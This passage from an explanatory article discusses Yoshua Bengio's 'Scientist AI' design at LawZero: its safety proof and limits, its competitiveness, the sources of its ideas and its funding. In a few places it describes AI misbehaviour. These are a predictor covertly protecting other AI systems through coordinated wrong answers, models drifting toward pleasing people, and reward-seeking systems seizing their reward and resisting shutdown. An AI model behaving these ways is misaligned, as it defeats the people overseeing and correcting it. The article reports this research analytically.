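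An invented example shows why coordination matters. Suppose a Predictor had to give 20 particular wrong answers to cause a disaster, and had a one-in-ten chance of giving each. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued similarly that predictors with goals take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

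The main question is whether the errors would be independent. If a Predictor acquired a tendency to protect other AI systems, that alone could cause all 20 errors. The relevant probability would then be the chance of acquiring the tendency, which might be far higher than the chance of 20 independent errors. Bengio and colleagues address this with a training method that removes the two most obvious sources of such a tendency, imitating people and pleasing them. But the method depends on labeling the data correctly, and they have not yet shown how to do this.

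Goals could also return after training if developers chose new Predictors according to how earlier ones performed in use, which the conditions forbid. A company might find this rule hard to accept, because it would normally keep the versions its customers liked and discard the rest. Over many versions, that selection could favor Predictors that please people, even if none of them learned from customer ratings.

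A predictor without goals can still influence what it predicts. For example, if many voters believe its election forecast, the forecast may change the result. To address this, the 2025 proposal lets users ask what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect, and a second copy of the system can withhold a forecast that would influence people in unacceptable ways.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the proof. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. It also measures safety against what one could reasonably predict from the data, so the guardrail will miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it. The agent in *Safe Option-Critic* had the same weakness, since it could not avoid a rare disaster it had never experienced. The Predictor, however, can learn from what people have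 written.

### Could Scientist AI compete?

According to Wiblin, the main practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that customers want agents and it is not one. Bengio replies that developers can build an agent around an honest Predictor. Ordinary code that people can inspect would supply the goals and propose actions, and the Predictor would estimate the consequences of those actions. He told Pomeroy and Whiting that such systems could eventually act in the world with "a kind of internal inhibition" against violating people's wishes.

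This would make the design more useful, but the safety proof covers only the Predictor. An agent with a badly chosen goal could use honest predictions to pursue that goal very effectively. Safety would then depend on the guardrail and the people who wrote the surrounding code. *AI Safety* supports using Scientist AI as one part of a wider system with independent checks and operational controls.

Critics also argue that frontier AI is advancing so quickly, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that Scientist AI need not cost more than current models, that developers could introduce it in stages, and that it might be more capable. He told 80,000 Hours that it required changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. If so, LawZero could reuse much of what the industry knows about training large models.

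Nobody will be able to judge the cost until LawZero has trained a large system. The Canadian and German money should help, and so should the computing resources Nvidia donated in July (LawZero, 2026). Scientist AI could be useful as a guardrail without being better than the leading agents at everything. But it could not fall too far behind them, because it would have to understand their plans well enough to recognize a dangerous one.

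### Why was Bengio more optimistic in January 2026?

Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. He was now very confident that researchers could build AI systems without hidden goals. He credited a line of thinking he had developed at LawZero rather than a single breakthrough, and expected it to succeed within "a reasonable number of years".

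Bengio admitted that few researchers concerned with catastrophic risk shared his confidence. He expressed that confidence before LawZero had published its full safety case, and well before it planned to show a working product. He was judging his own idea and may have been too hopeful about it.

His warnings in September do not necessarily mean that he had changed his mind again, since he could believe that a safe design was possible and still fear that companies would not adopt it in time. In January he was optimistic that a technical solution existed, but also said it would not be enough by itself, because companies were under heavy pressure to build more powerful agents and someone could misuse even a safe method. When he spoke to AFP, he was worried about what companies were already doing.

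### Where did these ideas come from?

If the 2017 grant prepared Bengio's later work, some of the grant's ideas or people should appear in Scientist AI. Scientist AI loosely resembles the method in Huang and colleagues' paper on learning from an expert, where the agent also considers several explanations of what it saw. But the two methods handle uncertainty differently. In the paper's example of two routes, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the top route earns 100 and a 20 percent chance that it earns 70, while the bottom route is certain to earn 90. A system that averages would take the top route, which earns 94 on average, but Huang and colleagues' cautious agent takes the bottom one.

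The other grant-funded paper has less in common with Bengio's recent safety work. Jain and colleagues made a reward-seeking agent more cautious by penalizing unpredictable results, whereas Bengio wants the Predictor to have no reward to seek. In a 2025 paper, he, Cohen and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking system would get the most reward by taking control of its own reward and preserving itself. Making its rewards more predictable does not remove that incentive.

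Scientist AI is much closer to the research on reasoning that Bengio was doing before he turned to safety. In March 2023, he and Hu proposed combining a compact model of the world with a large network that searches for answers consistent with it. The 2025 design is divided in almost the same way, into a world model and an inference machine. The Explainer is a new version of his attempt to give neural networks slow, deliberate reasoning.

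The generative flow network fits the design especially well because it proposes answers with probability proportional to their scores. In the software patch example, where the two theories scored 0.095 and 0.040, a network trained on those scores would propose the harmless theory about 70 percent of the time and the security-hole theory about 30 percent, as Bayesian statistics requires. Bengio did not develop the method only for safety, and ISED, Canada's industry ministry, credits it with speeding up the discovery of new drug molecules.

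Bengio's work on the method had begun by about the time the grant was due to end, so the grant could have paid for some of the early research. He was free to choose his projects, and Open Philanthropy wanted work on reliability. But no known paper of his credits the foundation, and in those years he was working on deliberate reasoning to make AI more capable. After 2023 he applied much of the same research to safety.

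Bengio's reasons for wanting an AI without goals come mostly from the literature on AI safety. He and his colleagues cite Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on why systems with goals may seek power and resist being switched off. Their argument about controlling the reward relies on a 2022 paper that Michael Cohen, now one of Bengio's coauthors, wrote with two colleagues. The grant may have helped Bengio learn this literature, but he could also have found it in Russell's book or while reading about safety in 2023.

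Few of Bengio's collaborators have a visible link to the grant. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper lists Krueger, Precup, Pineau, Jain, Khetarpal or Huang as an author. Mindermann, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, did his doctorate at Oxford. Two other co-authors of that paper, Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner, are very likely the Damiano and Pietro who asked donors to help them move to Montreal to work on safety under Bengio. They came because he was already committed to the subject.

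Mila itself mattered to this work. LawZero began there, and many of its researchers have connections to the institute, according to Riehl. But Mila would have been large and well funded without Open Philanthropy. Showing that the grant made Bengio more effective after his turn to AI risk would require finding a LawZero researcher it supported, or an idea in Scientist AI that came from a project it funded.

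### Did funders' money make Bengio alarmed?

A skeptic could conclude from this list of donors that Bengio warns of catastrophe because people who fear it pay for his work. Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn had all funded work on existential risk before they supported LawZero.

The dates do not fit this explanation of Bengio's turn to AI risk in 2023. The 2017 grant was due to end almost two years before he signed the open letter. While he was still receiving the grant, he told Ford that he was not concerned about superintelligence. When he changed his mind, Open Philanthropy's only known funding at Mila was whatever remained of the $237,931 for research on consciousness. The $2 million for Mila and the donations to LawZero came later.

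Bengio's warnings of catastrophe attracted money, as he could have expected, but he had little need of it because the Canadian government and technology companies were already funding his ordinary research generously. Someone mainly interested in funding would have had good reasons to keep making AI more capable. Just after signing the open letter, Bengio publicly distanced himself from the long-termism popular among AI safety's early funders, something he would have had reason to avoid if he were seeking their money.

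In his October 2026 letter, Bengio (2026) says his bias worked in the opposite direction. He writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and could not face the possibility that it might do harm. The letter is meant to persuade other researchers to leave their companies, so he has a reason to emphasize how much he once resembled them. Still, it is plausible that someone who had spent his career on deep learning would be slow to accept that it was dangerous.

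LawZero's current funders also have varied interests. If Canada and Germany pay the full $216 million, they will have given about six times the $35 million LawZero had raised from donors by the time of the Gates grant. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the investment partly as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it has little to gain from a halt to AI development.

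Bengio's need to raise money is a better reason for caution about what he says now. He leads an organization that plans to employ more than 200 people, and its case for funding depends on two claims, that advanced AI is very dangerous and that Scientist AI could make it safer. Bengio would find it hard to give up either claim. This does not make him wrong, but outside researchers should test Scientist AI before anyone relies on his confidence in it. Funders may also have affected how many people hear his warnings, since they can choose to support scientists who are already alarmed.
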